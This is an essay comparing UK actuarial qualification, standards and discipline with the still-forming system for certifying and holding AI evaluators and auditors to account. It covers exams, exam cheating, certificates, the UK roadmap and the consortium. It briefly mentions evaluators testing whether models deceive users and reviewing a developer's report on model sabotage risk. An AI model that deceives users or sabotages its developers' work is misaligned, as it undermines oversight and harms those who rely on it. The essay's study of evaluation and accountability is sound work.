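# Actuarial professional standards and discipline as a model for holding AI evaluators to account

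## Actuaries, AI evaluators and the problem of holding experts to account

An actuary uses statistics and financial models to value uncertain future payments, mainly for insurers and pension schemes. In the United Kingdom, actuaries pass examinations, follow technical standards and are subject to a disciplinary scheme. An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Evaluators have no comparable system, though governments, researchers and companies are now proposing parts of one.

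Actuaries and AI evaluators both make judgments that other people rely on but cannot check. A member of a pension scheme has no practical way to tell whether the scheme holds enough money to pay her in thirty years. A hospital that buys an AI system cannot tell whether the safety tests behind it would have caught a dangerous fault. Checking would require an expert's training and, usually, access to confidential data. Waiting to see whether the expert was right doesn't help much, because a mistake would become clear only after the money was gone or the harm had happened.

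### What an actuary decides

At the end of the year, a motor insurer might have paid £6 million on that year's accidents. Injury claims take years to settle, so the insurer has to set money aside now for the many payments still to come. An actuary estimates this sum, called the reserve. In the simplest version of a standard method, the chain ladder, she works out what share of the eventual cost the insurer had paid by the same stage in earlier years. If the average was 40 per cent and the latest year follows the same pattern, its total cost will be £6 million ÷ 0.40, or £15 million. After subtracting the £6 million already paid, the reserve should be £9 million.

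Anyone can check the division, but the 40 per cent is a judgment. If the courts have slowed down, this year's payments may amount to only 36 per cent of the total, which would bring the eventual cost to about £16.7 million and raise the reserve by nearly a fifth, to £10.7 million. The insurer's managers may prefer the lower figure, since every pound left out of the reserve adds to this year's profit. Policyholders with long-running claims stand to lose if that figure proves too low, and they may not learn of it for years.

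### Who regulates actuaries in the UK

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), a chartered professional body, has primary responsibility for regulating its members. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a regulator better known for its work on company accounts and audit, sets technical standards and oversees the IFoA. The FRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the IFoA, in force since July 2014, sets out this split. Financial regulators supervise the firms that employ actuaries and vet the people who hold certain posts in them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers, must approve anyone who becomes an insurer's Chief Actuary or With-Profits Actuary. The latter advises the board on policies whose payouts depend partly on the insurer's discretion.

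| Body | What it does | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| IFoA | Runs examinations and continuing training; sets the ethical code; issues practising certificates; handles disciplinary cases that do not affect the public interest | Its members, as individuals |
| FRC | Sets Technical Actuarial Standards (TASs); oversees the IFoA's regulation of its members; investigates public-interest disciplinary cases | The IFoA, and members whose work falls within the standards |
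| Financial regulators, such as the PRA | Supervise firms; approve the holders of senior posts, some of them actuarial | Firms, and the people in those posts |

*The Actuaries' Code*, the IFoA's ethical code, applies to every member and was revised in September 2025. Its six principles are integrity, competence and care, impartiality, compliance, speaking up, and communication. A member who breaches them may face disciplinary proceedings.

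The layers overlap. According to the IFoA's *Practising Certificates Handbook*, a qualified member also needs a practising certificate to become a Chief Actuary, a With-Profits Actuary or the Scheme Actuary of a defined benefit pension scheme. A life insurer's Chief Actuary therefore needs both the IFoA's certificate and the PRA's approval, and does much of her work under the FRC's standards. The PRA's power comes from legislation, while the FRC's role rests on an agreement that either side may leave. In December 2025 the government dropped a plan to put that role into statute, according to the IFoA's *The future of UK actuarial regulation* (2025).

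### Who tests AI systems, and what binds them

The companies that build AI systems are the first to test them. Their staff have the widest access, but they work for firms that want to release products on time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. ("Frontier" means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.) One remedy would be to make this in-house checking more formal. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adapts professional internal auditing standards to AI developers.

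The best-known private evaluators outside the AI companies are METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people using them. A few evaluators now place staff inside the developers they assess. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

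Commercial audit firms are the newest entrants, and demand for them is about to grow. In September 2026 six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called it a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

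Two people in the audit industry have objected that nobody has set rules for the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the deal. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. Both work for firms that could profit from rules favouring established assessors. They are probably still right that rules are missing, because people with no commercial interest describe the problem similarly.

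At present an evaluator's main reasons to do good work are the contract with the client and the hope of more business. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators typically work under bespoke, confidential contracts, that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, and that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Reputation matters too, but it is a weak signal. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". An impressive LinkedIn profile doesn't show whether its owner has ever done the work, so large companies tend to call one of a few familiar names. Politics also affects reputation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some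 evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

Both mechanisms punish unwelcome work as readily as careless work. A developer can drop an evaluator for finding a fault as easily as for missing one. No body is responsible for hearing complaints from others who relied on the result. They could go to court, but Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation on private AI verifiers, considers it almost entirely unsettled who would be liable if a system passed an evaluation and then caused harm.

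### Certification, registration, accreditation and licensing

Proposals to fill the gap rely on several terms that writers often use loosely. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines *certification* as recognition of an individual's competence, usually after training and examinations. *Accreditation* is recognition, generally by an official body, that an organisation is competent to do assurance work, though Fathom also applies the word to individuals. *Registration* is entry on an official or professional list, whose keeper can remove people who break its rules. *Licensing* is permission to do work that is prohibited without a licence.

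Restricting a title achieves less than licensing the work. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) gives the example of Canada, where every province and territory reserves the title of software engineer. Each regulates the practice of software engineering differently, and regulators have had trouble because it overlaps with ordinary software development. A licence for AI evaluation would probably have the same problem, since engineers at AI developers run tests every day.

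British actuaries are subject to several of these devices at once. Passing the examinations is a form of certification. The IFoA accredits employers through a Quality Assurance Scheme, and the PRA's approval works much like a licence for one post in one firm. The choices for AI are still open. A UK consortium plans to compare certification with registration, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, while some American proposals would license organisations instead of people. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading version, in which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) to certify developers against them.

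Assessments are also classified by the assessor's relationship to the company. Groves and colleagues call an assessment first-party if a company assesses its own products or practices, second-party if the assessor has a contract with the company, and third-party if there is no such contract, for instance because a government appointed the assessor. By these definitions, much of what people call third-party auditing is second-party, including the work of any auditor whom a developer hires under the White House commitment. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for outside assessors generally. Sullivan, in an interview with Fathom, calls audit firms the second party and the accreditors above them the third. A Chief Actuary, who normally works inside the insurer, makes first-party assessments under any of these definitions.

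### The actuary and the financial auditor as models

The usual model for AI evaluators is the financial auditor. Brundage and colleagues think financial auditing offers perhaps the richest set of analogies, and Fathom calls it perhaps the closest. Auditors see a company's confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. They have rules on conflicts of interest and distinguish sharply between error and fraud. Brundage and colleagues also cite the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily end up in that position because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

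This literature hardly mentions actuaries. NiFhaolain and colleagues want a statutory "AI Architect" who would sign off certain systems and be personally accountable for them, but they base the role on doctors, engineers and lawyers. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from food and product safety, safety-critical engineering, penetration testing and financial auditing. In the IFoA's *Why actuaries are uniquely positioned to lead AI governance*, actuaries themselves make a different claim, that their skills suit them to run AI governance inside organisations.

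Yet actuaries and AI evaluators both use models to say something about events that have not happened, which financial auditors mostly do not do. As Fathom points out, an auditor examines a fixed set of books at a defined point in time. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get an AI system to help with a cyberattack, and it refuses every time. A system that gave in to 1 per cent of such attempts would still refuse all 300 about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At the conventional 95 per cent confidence, the result is therefore compatible with 10,000 successes in a million attempts. Even that bound assumes that real attackers will behave like the testers, an assumption that plays the same part as the insurer's 40 per cent.

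The auditor's work does include some forecasts, because an insurer's accounts contain reserves, and for these the auditor turns to an actuary. The IFoA requires a practising certificate for the role of Reviewing Actuary, who advises the auditor of a life insurer. An actuary inside the firm therefore produces the estimate, and an outside auditor examines it with another actuary's help.

Plans for AI auditing tend to neglect the inner layer. A Chief Actuary works for the insurer but has professional duties of her own. Under the IFoA's *APS L1*, a standard for life insurance actuaries, a Chief Actuary who departs from generally accepted practice in a way that significantly changes the results must disclose her reasons. NiFhaolain and colleagues want something similar for their AI Architect, modelled on the in-house solicitor, whose professional obligations override the employer's wishes. They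 would add protection against dismissal. It is unclear how well such a duty would hold up when the employer controls pay and promotion, but a developer's own testers currently have no professional duty at all. Outside audits would not make up for this, because a careless or submissive in-house team can undermine even an honest audit. Brundage and colleagues explain that auditors at the lower levels of assurance rely heavily on information from the company, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest level.

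The comparison is weakest on data. The actuary in the motor example took her 40 per cent from years of completed claims, and in time she will learn from the payments how far off she was. Evaluators have no comparable record for the outcomes that worry people most. Brundage and colleagues describe frontier AI risks as novel, potentially catastrophic and so poorly characterised that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether. They checked their list of risk categories against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms and failures. But reported incidents alone can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many uses of AI passed without one. The systems also change quickly, so a result from last month may not apply to the current version.

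Thin data makes both estimation and discipline harder. A panel can decide whether an actuary fell short by comparing her work with what competent colleagues do. Brown told Fathom that AI has no hard standard yet for sufficient testing, and Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said she has to work out with every client what a good result would be. An evaluator accused of testing too little could fairly answer that nobody has settled how much is enough.

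Actuaries do not always have long records either. In 2025 the IFoA reviewed its members' climate and sustainability work, which one contributor called an emerging and still relatively novel area for the profession in the IFoA's *Professional standards*. Past claims are a poor guide to future ones as the climate changes, so this kind of work probably offers better lessons about AI than motor insurance does.

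## How a person qualifies as an actuary

Suppose a mathematics graduate takes a job with the motor insurer from the earlier example and hopes one day to choose the 40 per cent herself. She first joins the IFoA as a student member, which binds her to the Actuaries' Code years before she can call herself a qualified actuary. She qualifies as an actuary when she completes the broad, general training to become an Associate. She can then specialise to become a Fellow, and only Fellows can meet the legal requirements for some UK jobs. Anyone who has joined since January 2019 must become an Associate before becoming a Fellow.

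### The examinations

According to the IFoA's *Qualification Handbook 2025 / 2026* (2025), the route to Fellowship has thirteen subjects in four stages. The study hours below come from the IFoA's *Curriculum*.

| Stage | Subjects | What candidates do | Recommended study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Principles | Seven, in statistics, actuarial mathematics and business | Analyse real data in the programming language R, value financial products, run a simulated business | 1,280 hours |
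| Core Practices | Three: actuarial practice, modelling and communication | Apply the principles to practical problems, document a model, explain results to people without technical training | 580 hours |
| Specialist Principles | Two of the candidate's choice, such as insurance reserving and pricing | Analyse hypothetical cases in one area of practice | 400 hours |
| Specialist Advanced | One, such as general insurance | Recommend a course of action in a complex case | 300 hours |

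The first two stages lead to Associateship. Most of the exams are held twice a year, in April and September, and the study hours add up to 2,560. Studying ten hours a week on top of a job, someone who never fails an exam would need nearly five years. The IFoA says only "several years". In 2025–26 it admitted 865 new Fellows and 748 new Associates, according to the IFoA's *Qualify and learn*, and its April and September sessions involved more than 27,000 exams.

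The IFoA grants exemptions from subjects for university courses that cover the same material and for some other professional qualifications, if the award is no more than five years old. One student quoted in *Qualify and learn* had gained six of the seven Core Principles subjects through an accredited degree. If those were the six with the longest study times, the degree replaced 1,200 hours of study, or almost half the route.

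When the IFoA grants exemptions from its exams for a degree, it relies on the university's examiners. It therefore reviews the courses, and in 2025–26 it renewed its accreditation of 54 degree programmes at 38 universities. It also relies on the documents submitted to support exemptions. The IFoA (2026) published a disciplinary case in which a student member admitted a charge over incorrect degree documents submitted to gain exemptions.

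### Work experience and professional training

Besides passing the exams, the graduate needs at least 24 months of recorded work experience to become an Associate. Fellowship takes at least 36 months, including 12 after she becomes an Associate. Every year she must write short accounts of her work to earn at least three credits, and record two hours of formal learning. Each account describes a task and what she learned from it, and she must confirm that she has discussed it with her supervisor or line manager. The IFoA audits these records and may contact the supervisor. A student who fails to correct poor records can lose a year's experience.

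This record is fairly weak evidence of skill, because the candidate writes it herself and the supervisor usually works for the same employer. An auditor can establish that she did the work and thought about it, but would struggle to tell from a paragraph whether she did it well.

Training in professional conduct takes at most thirteen hours, compared with 2,560 for the exam subjects. A trainee first takes an online course of up to five hours on the regulatory system and the Code, and must score 60 per cent on its multiple-choice questions. In a second course, of up to eight hours, she discusses case studies with a specialist in ethics and an actuary. She will probably learn most of what she knows about professional behaviour from her colleagues, whether their example is good or bad.

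### Learning after qualification

Once she qualifies, she comes under the IFoA's continuing professional development (CPD) scheme, which dates from 2020. She must do at least two hours of professional skills training a year and, before she renews her membership, declare that she has met the scheme's requirements. She must also have, or arrange, a reflective practice discussion, in which she reviews what she has learned and plans what to learn next.

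The IFoA leads some of these discussions itself, choosing newly qualified members, holders of practising certificates and a wider random sample. It reports holding 47 group sessions with more than 220 recently qualified members, and says that 95 per cent of those who answered a survey said the session had offered a new perspective or improved their view of CPD. Members evidently like the sessions, but it is harder to measure whether their work improves.

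In July 2026 the IFoA's Regulatory Board, which oversees its work as a regulator, approved a cut of about 40 per cent in the number of members sampled under the scheme (*Minutes Regulatory Board*, 2026). A single facilitator will now run the discussions. Board members asked whether the scheme had matured enough to need less checking or whether the IFoA was short of resources. They accepted the cut on condition that staff monitor its effects. The decision matters because the IFoA does not re-examine its members. A Fellow can practise for thirty years on exams she passed in her twenties, and for most of that time CPD is the only routine check on whether she has kept up.

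### The American route

In the United States, several organisations share the work that the IFoA does alone. The Society of Actuaries examines candidates mainly for life insurance, health and pensions, while the Casualty Actuarial Society examines those who work in property and liability insurance. The graduate in the motor example would probably choose the Casualty Actuarial Society. The American Academy of Actuaries publishes the US Qualification Standards, which govern who may issue a statement of actuarial opinion, such as the signed opinion on an insurer's reserves.

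To sign an opinion under the general US standard, an actuary needs a credential, three years of responsible actuarial experience, knowledge of the relevant US law and practice, and 30 hours of continuing education a year. Opinions filed with insurance regulators carry extra requirements. Actuaries must decide each time whether they meet the requirements, and can face discipline if they decide wrongly. American actuaries therefore need continuing education to sign opinions, whereas British actuaries need it to remain practising members.

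### What the qualification certifies

A new Fellow has shown that she knows the syllabus and has spent at least three years applying it at work under supervision. She has also accepted duties that the IFoA can enforce. The main advantage over a degree is that the IFoA can discipline her for careless work ten years later, which a university will not do.

The qualification is much weaker evidence of how well an actuary will judge a situation that nobody has prepared her for. The specialist exams do call for judgment, since candidates have to weigh up a hypothetical case and recommend what to do. But examiners mark against a schedule, so they need cases whose good answers they can list. A candidate gets marks for writing that slower courts might distort the pattern of claims payments. At work, she has to notice the distortion in the figures without being told to look for it, and then defend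 a higher reserve to a manager who wants a lower one.

Fellowship does not prove competence for every job, so the IFoA also issues practising certificates. In July 2026 its Regulatory Board agreed that competence remained an important public-interest question in certain high-risk areas that need no certificate. Members had mixed views on a voluntary certificate for those areas and asked for more work.

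### Cheating and how the IFoA tries to stop it

The qualification process assumes that candidates sit their own exams without help. In August 2024 the IFoA announced that its exams would return to a closed-book format and that candidates would take them online under remote supervision. Cheating was among its concerns. The IFoA's *Learning group update*, written before the decision, mentions research on preventing and detecting cheating, as well as the challenges that generative AI posed for assessments.

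The change went badly at first. Technical problems prevented the IFoA from running every exam remotely in 2025, so it offered exam centres as well. Candidates' average satisfaction fell from 7.48 out of 10 in April 2024 to 5.33 a year later, according to the IFoA's *April 2025 exam experience feedback* (2025). It recovered only to 6.19 that September (IFoA, *September 2025 Exam Experience Survey findings*, 2026). The IFoA (2025) acknowledged that a fault in the exam platform had delayed the start of two September papers for many candidates, and said it had taken the delays into account in marking.

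Most candidates now sit the exams in a supervised room. In July 2026 the Regulatory Board heard that the IFoA allowed remote sittings only in exceptional circumstances and with extra controls, but for the April 2026 session the IFoA (2026) had planned a split of 80 per cent in person and 20 per cent online to meet demand.

The rules prohibit AI translation software and generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. Policies introduced for April 2026 set out what candidates may have in the room and restrict smart devices. The Actuaries Institute's *Resilience and progress* (2026) confirms that candidates in the Australian body's exams have no access to AI tools either.

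The IFoA enforces its rules by checking candidates' identities, watching them during the exam and reviewing every script afterwards. Markers and whistleblowers can also report suspicions. Penalties range from an advisory letter to disqualification with a ban of up to 24 months. The IFoA rarely refers a case to its disciplinary system, and does so for serious and repeated behaviour.

As a result, the IFoA publishes little about ordinary exam cheating. The Regulatory Board decided in July 2026 to keep handling the disclosure of serious misconduct through the disciplinary system. It privately discussed the findings of a review of exam integrity.

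Much of the public detail comes from Australia instead. Some members of the Actuaries Institute, the Australian professional body, take IFoA exams for the foundation stage of their qualification, and the Institute publishes a notice when the IFoA penalises them. The Institute's *Disciplinary Scheme Notices* list three penalised students in March 2024, two in September 2025 and one in October 2025. Its March *Disciplinary Scheme Notice* (2026) lists eight more, whom the IFoA reported in December 2025.

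The largest group followed in July 2026. The Actuaries Institute's *Disciplinary Scheme Notice* of August 2026 covers 21 students, 16 of whom the IFoA found to have broken the rules:

| Outcome | Students |
|---|---|
| Disqualified from the session, no ban | 6 |
| Disqualified and banned for 6 months | 2 |
| Disqualified and banned for 12 months | 2 |
| Disqualified and banned for 18 months | 1 |
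| Disqualified and banned for 24 months | 5 |
| Dismissed by the panel, with a written warning | 2 |
| Dismissed before reaching the panel | 3 |

The notices do not give the number of candidates, so the rise from eight to sixteen might reflect more cheating, closer monitoring or more Australians sitting exams remotely.

Some students kept a phone within reach or changed their answers after the exam had ended, and one had handwritten notes. In other cases the evidence was indirect. Reviewers saw candidates repeatedly look away from the screen, or type while nothing appeared on it, and suspected a second device or hidden notes. An invigilator in the room could have checked for these. Two students received 12-month bans on this kind of evidence. Another received 24 months for conduct that the notice describes in almost the same words, and the published reasons do not explain the difference.

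A strict rule removes the need to prove cheating, but it catches careless candidates as well as dishonest ones. One student in the group reported in December 2025 lost an appeal over a phone within reach of the desk. The published finding does not include any use of the phone. The IFoA disqualified the student from that exam and will keep the misconduct on their record for five years.

There is some evidence that cheating had not badly distorted the results. Examiners told the Regulatory Board in July 2026 that pass rates had stayed "broadly stable" after the return to supervised rooms. If many candidates had been passing by cheating at home, the rate would probably have dropped. But the Chief Examiner agrees the pass mark during marking and may change it between sessions, for instance if a paper was unusually hard. A lower pass mark could therefore hide a fall in performance.

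### A syllabus that examiners agree on

Supervision is of little use if examiners can't agree on what a good answer looks like. For each subject, the IFoA publishes a syllabus and sells "core reading", which gives candidates, tutors and examiners the same account of what they need to know.

Before marking begins, senior examiners mark at least three scripts and the other markers mark the same ones. They meet to compare results and, where necessary, amend the marking schedule. The markers then try three more scripts, and the IFoA gives further support to any whose marks are too far out, or removes them. Two people mark every script without knowing the candidate's name or each other's marks. Even so, the IFoA accepts that their marks may differ by up to ten. If the pass mark is 60 and the two markers award 62 and 57, a senior examiner marks the whole script again.

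Such close agreement is possible because the material changes slowly. The IFoA reviews its subjects every year, publishing each syllabus in the spring of the year before the exams, and made no significant changes for 2027. A larger reform is under way, partly because the IFoA's board wants a curriculum that can adapt to AI and advanced computing, but it will take years. The IFoA scheduled a decision on the overall framework for September 2026 and another major approval for early 2027, both before anyone starts developing the new material.

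Keeping a syllabus current also requires someone to challenge the people who write it. Members of the Regulatory Board worried in July 2026 that the IFoA might rely too heavily on the individuals who lead each module. Staff replied that no module leader could change the content alone and that employers, universities and examiners all had a say. The IFoA's *Regulatory Board Report 2023–2025* records that information about education was not always reaching the Board in time. The Board has now secured a right to be consulted before significant changes.

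This pace works for actuaries because their methods change slowly. The chain ladder method that the graduate learns as a student will almost certainly still be in use when she becomes a Fellow. In parts of AI evaluation, accepted methods may last only a year, and examiners would then have to mark candidates down for answers that were correct when they began studying.

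## Certificates and accreditation for AI evaluators

Several organisations already set exams in AI auditing, even though the material dates quickly. A software tester moving into AI evaluation might want a qualification to show clients. The certificates on sale are all voluntary, so she could work without one, and some are not open to her.

### What is on sale

The easiest certificate to enter for is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) from IAPP, an association for people who work in privacy and AI governance. Candidates start by buying the exam, according to IAPP's *Certification process*. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study, against 2,560 for an actuarial Fellowship, and lists no requirement for work experience. The 100 multiple-choice questions cover AI law and how organisations should govern the AI they build or use. In one sample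 question, the correct answer is that a system is explainable when people can understand its input, output and functioning. An evaluator could pass without ever having tested a model. That is reasonable for a governance certificate, but a client might take it as evidence that the holder can test models.

A researcher who has tested frontier models for years would have to qualify as an auditor or accountant before sitting ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) exam. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, the exam is open only to people who already hold ISACA's own qualification for IT auditors or one of several accountancy and internal audit qualifications, and those in the second group must also focus on IT audit or advice. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists 46 per cent of the 90-question exam as AI operations, 33 per cent as governance and risk, and 21 per cent as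 audit tools and techniques.

BABL AI, the assurance firm that Shea Brown runs, offers something closer to a training course for AI auditors. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes five courses of about a week each, a practical project, and a supervised exam of about 40 questions over Zoom. In a sample case, a company's algorithm for ranking job applicants selects 40 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. Candidates calculate the ratio of the two rates (0.75), then explain in their own words how such a system might discriminate and how they would test for it. The explanation takes some judgment, but BABL AI says that the training does not equip anyone to audit without a more experienced auditor's supervision. It designed the certification mainly for its own teams and admits outsiders only in some circumstances.

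*AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) attributes a programme of almost the same name to the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA). It is probably the same programme, since BABL AI's *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program* lists Brown as a founding member of the association. In 2024 the IAAA was still writing its code of conduct, which BABL AI hoped to adopt eventually. In the meantime BABL AI borrowed codes from accountants and from ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI.

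ForHumanity awards a Certified Auditor title to people who pass a series of exams. Every candidate must take its *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)*, a course that teaches the organisation's own certification scheme and audit manuals.

| Certificate | Who can get it | What it tests | Conduct and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP (IAPP) | Anyone who buys and passes the exam | AI law and governance | Continuing education; IAPP can suspend or revoke |
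| AAIA (ISACA) | Qualified auditors and accountants | AI operations, governance, audit techniques | Ten hours of AI training a year; ethics code with a complaints procedure |
| Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor (BABL AI) | People who complete five courses and a project | Risk, governance, machine learning, statistics, audit | Yearly renewal; ethics code, but no removal procedure in the handbook |
| Certified Auditor (ForHumanity) | People who take the foundation course and pass the exams | ForHumanity's audit scheme and criteria | Ethics code |

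ISACA's way of dealing with bad work is the closest to the actuarial profession's. Its *Code of Professional Ethics* requires certification holders to show due diligence and professional care, lets anyone who witnesses a breach report it, and provides for disciplinary measures, so a client could complain about a careless AI audit. ISACA's *Our People are Our Strength*, which deals with complaints about impartiality, includes loss of certification among the possible penalties. But an auditor who lost the AAIA certification could keep auditing AI systems, because the work does not require it.

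BABL AI's certification is arguably stricter than the actuarial scheme about keeping up to date. Holders renew it each year through a short refresher exam, continuing education or both, whereas the IFoA never re-examines its members. Holders of the AAIA must renew it every three years, without another exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*.

### Why the UK government chose to certify people

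The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts from the difficulty of telling good AI assurance providers from bad ones. AI assurance is a broad term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, and more than 500 companies sold it in the UK. The government found that the quality of their services was unclear and that the existing certificates were hard to judge. None of the certificates came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

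It considered three ways to improve matters. The first was to certify or register individuals with the right skills. The second was to certify processes, so that a firm could earn a quality mark for, say, how it tests a model for bias. The third was to have UKAS accredit whole firms.

Process certification has been slow in cybersecurity, where one international scheme takes six months to a year on average and many firms have stayed out because of the cost. The government also noted that AI assurance firms combine methods differently for each client. It worried most that a quality mark might lead people to think experts agreed on a method when they did not, and discourage firms from changing the method as practice improved.

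Accreditation had a related problem, because UKAS needs standards to assess firms against and few exist. UKAS was running a pilot for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. That certificate shows that a company has a management system, but it does not show that anyone there can test a model competently.

The government therefore thought that certifying people was the most promising route in the near term. Firms could use qualified staff to win business, and newcomers would have a recognised way into the profession, which they now lack. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. But the government said that setting up a regulated industry body and professional standard straight away "may be premature". Nobody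 had settled the profession's scope or the skills it required, and it overlapped with data science, cybersecurity and privacy, which had their own certificates.

The argument against certifying processes also applies, to some extent, to certifying people. If experts disagree about how to run a bias audit, examiners will struggle to decide whether a candidate has run one well. The government could reply that a person can learn a better method next year, whereas a certified process stays fixed until somebody certifies a new one. This reply works if the exam tests skills that outlast particular methods, but not if candidates just memorise current methods.

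### The consortium

In June 2026, the government launched the preparatory group that the roadmap had promised, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium. Emma McGuigan is its chair, and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, is vice chair. The other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith. The founding members have plenty of experience in standards and measurement, but they do not include a specialist frontier evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research.

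The consortium, which has an initial term of one year, is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different assurance roles need, and map the information that evaluators need from their clients. Certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditing, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) by techUK, the trade association that runs the consortium's industry advisory group. All three tasks were still under way when techUK's *One year on* announced a meeting for 28 September to review progress.

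The UK does not yet have its own certification scheme for AI evaluators, and the consortium's planned code of ethics will be voluntary. Actuaries also have an ethical code, but the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries can discipline members who ignore it. Unless a professional body makes the consortium's code a condition of membership, an evaluator who breaks it will risk little more than embarrassment.

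### What practitioners think

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners between November 2024 and February 2025 for *Going pro?*, a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group. Nearly all favoured some form of certification or accreditation. They broadly agreed that the work requires technical, legal and risk management knowledge, and that hardly anyone has all three in depth. They preferred teams of specialists to generalists with a little of each. Many considered a solid grounding in data science and statistics critical.

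But the interviewees disagreed about specifics. Several with backgrounds in fields such as finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as shorthand with clients. They also disagreed about whether a flawed standard is better than none. A common example was New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law relies on a ratio like the one in BABL AI's sample question and takes no account of accuracy, so a tool that chose applicants at random would probably do well. Some interviewees still thought the law had helped make audits normal, while others feared that standards like this would reduce assurance to box-ticking.

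ISO/IEC 42001 caused similar frustration. One auditor said some of its criteria were "not really useful" because a company could meet them by doing almost nothing or by doing an enormous amount.

Many interviewees suggested that their own organisation should do the certifying. Some of them have a direct financial interest, since the acknowledgements name the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, as well as IAPP. Their support for certification is therefore weak evidence that it works, and their doubts are more informative. One interviewee with a stake in certification said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real capability, and that it was hard to tell which were which. Another said that many people "in the trenches" already had the expertise and did not need another certificate. Groves and colleagues conclude that if experienced people don't get certified, holding a certificate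 could mark someone out as a beginner.

The study offers less evidence about frontier evaluation. Only two interviewees gave model evaluation as their field, though two others withheld theirs. One participant said that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with some autonomy, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is even roughly right, a certificate in evaluating one would be weak evidence of competence in evaluating the other.

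### A basic tier with specialist endorsements

Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme that tries to allow for this variety. They call it accreditation, for individuals as well as organisations. All auditors would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialist areas. The paper suggests several, including capability evaluation, information security, biosecurity, alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend) and control (whether safeguards would hold if it did not).

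Organisations would earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality management systems. Governments might require it when they buy AI services. People without the credential could still do defined parts of an audit, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to draw on universities, where graduate students and other researchers already have many of the skills and could take a supplementary course. An oversight body could withdraw the credential for serious failures, which would give the credential more force than most of the certificates now on sale.

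This broadly resembles the actuarial route, in which general training comes before specialisation. The IFoA, however, had decades to work out what belonged in each part. Brundage and colleagues name the endorsements but do not say what a candidate would have to do to earn one, and in some of these areas it would be hard to find enough examiners who agreed.

### The software engineers' exam

The main objection to all these schemes is that AI evaluation has no agreed body of knowledge to test candidates on. American software engineers had much the same argument a generation ago. When Texas began to license them as professional engineers in 1998, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing researchers and professionals, was working with the IEEE Computer Society to define what a software engineer should know.

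In May 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature, and in 2000 the ACM left the joint project because it had become too closely tied to licensing. The ACM argued that software engineering was too immature for a licence to guarantee much, so licensing would give the public false assurance. It also objected that the states' licensing system, built around fields such as civil engineering, would keep out many of the best software engineers.

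Supporters replied that software already controlled medical devices and other equipment that could kill people. They argued that a state that required a licence to design a bridge had no good reason to be less strict about the software in a radiotherapy machine. They saw the licence as proof of minimum competence and did not expect it to identify the best engineers.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the licensing exams for American engineers, first offered a software engineering exam in April 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. In March 2018 the council announced that it would drop the exam after April 2019.

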